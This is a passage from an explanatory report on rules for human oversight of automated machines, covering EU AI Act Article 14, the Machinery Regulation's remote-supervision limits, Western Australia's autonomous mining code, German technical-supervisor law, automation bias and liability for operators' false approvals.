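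There is no settled way for an inspector to test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A control room could pass a checklist by having a stop button and a training slide on automation bias. A seeded test would be at the demanding end of the range and, unlike the checklist, could reveal an operator who approves everything.

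Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result separately, but only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, and with exceptions for policing and border control.

The EU AI Act's main high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* gives the date as 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

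The same law removed machinery from the Act's direct scope. Machinery joined trains and cars in a group of products to which Article 14 does not apply directly, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Among machines in the three sectors, Article 14 is therefore likely to apply directly only to surgical robots. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the change because workers can die when AI in a machine fails. The requirements should still come to cover machinery, since EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* reports that the Commission must add them to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

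Those machinery rules go further than the AI Act on remote supervision. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2023) covers autonomous mobile machinery and will replace the current directive on 20 January 2027 (CECheck, *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*). A remote supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The controls must work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices are operating. The machine must carry out its own safety functions even when the supervisor has ordered it to move.

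A haul truck controller who sees a map but not the road would have trouble meeting the visibility condition, although the regulation does not define "indirectly". The regulation would not bind the Australian mines, and it excludes railways, most road vehicles and farm tractors. For visibility, it requires only that a picture be available. An operator could press "start" without looking at the picture, and the machine would still comply if its own sensors stopped it for a person.

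### Australian mines and German roads

Under Western Australia's code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (Department of Mines and Petroleum, 2015), mines should consider human factors such as how people respond to warnings, and must document an assessment of each worker's competence. Inspectors can refer to the code in a notice and courts can accept it as evidence, but a mine may comply with the law in another way if that is at least as safe.

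The code does not apply to remote operations centres, so it does not cover a controller who clears trucks from a distant city, even though that person can see less of the pit than anyone working there. The competence assessment also takes place before the work starts. It can show that a controller knows the procedure, as the Irish operator did at an assessment five months before Ashfield, but not how carefully they check during routine work.

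German road law comes closest to regulating the confirmation itself. Since 2021, the Road Traffic Act has required a "technical supervisor" for driverless vehicles. If such a vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as crossing a solid line to pass an obstruction, it must stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor may release the manoeuvre only if the data are good enough and the manoeuvre would not endanger anyone. Even then, the vehicle must refuse a manoeuvre that would put people at risk.

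This gives the vehicle a second chance to catch a false release, a check that may have been missing in Austin. But the German procedure gives the supervisor a suggested answer, which encourages automation bias more than an open question would.

The two European regulations, the chapters of the Australian code and the German statute set no maximum miss rate, minimum checking time or limit on the number of machines per operator. The closest parallel is in aviation. According to Buser and colleagues, the European Union requires extra training for screeners whose detection of false items falls below a threshold. Regulators can set such a threshold because airports already measure detection. They could not enforce a maximum miss rate for remote operators until the operators' employers also measured detection.

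### Who answers for a false release?

Under German law, a vehicle's registered keeper, usually the company that runs it, is liable to injured people even if nobody was careless. An injured person can therefore claim from the keeper without proving what the technical supervisor saw. A supervisor who negligently approves a manoeuvre can also be liable, and the keeper must have insurance that covers the supervisor as well.

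The other rules divide duties among several parties but do not specify who is liable. Under the machinery regulation, a manufacturer cannot rely on the remote supervisor as a substitute for the machine's own safety functions. If a machine started on a mistaken command and hit someone its sensors should have detected, the manufacturer would have to explain why those functions had not prevented the accident. The Australian code lists legal duties for employers, employees and equipment designers, and more than one of them may have breached their duties in the same incident.

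Apart from any legal liability, organisations tend to blame the operator, as happened in most of the British railway industry's reports on signalling errors. The system records the button press but often not the reasons for it. Judging the operator fairly requires a recording of exactly what they saw, how long it was on the screen and how many other queries were waiting. It would also help to know how often other operators miss the same scene in a seeded test. If half of them miss it, retraining the one who was on duty will not improve safety much.
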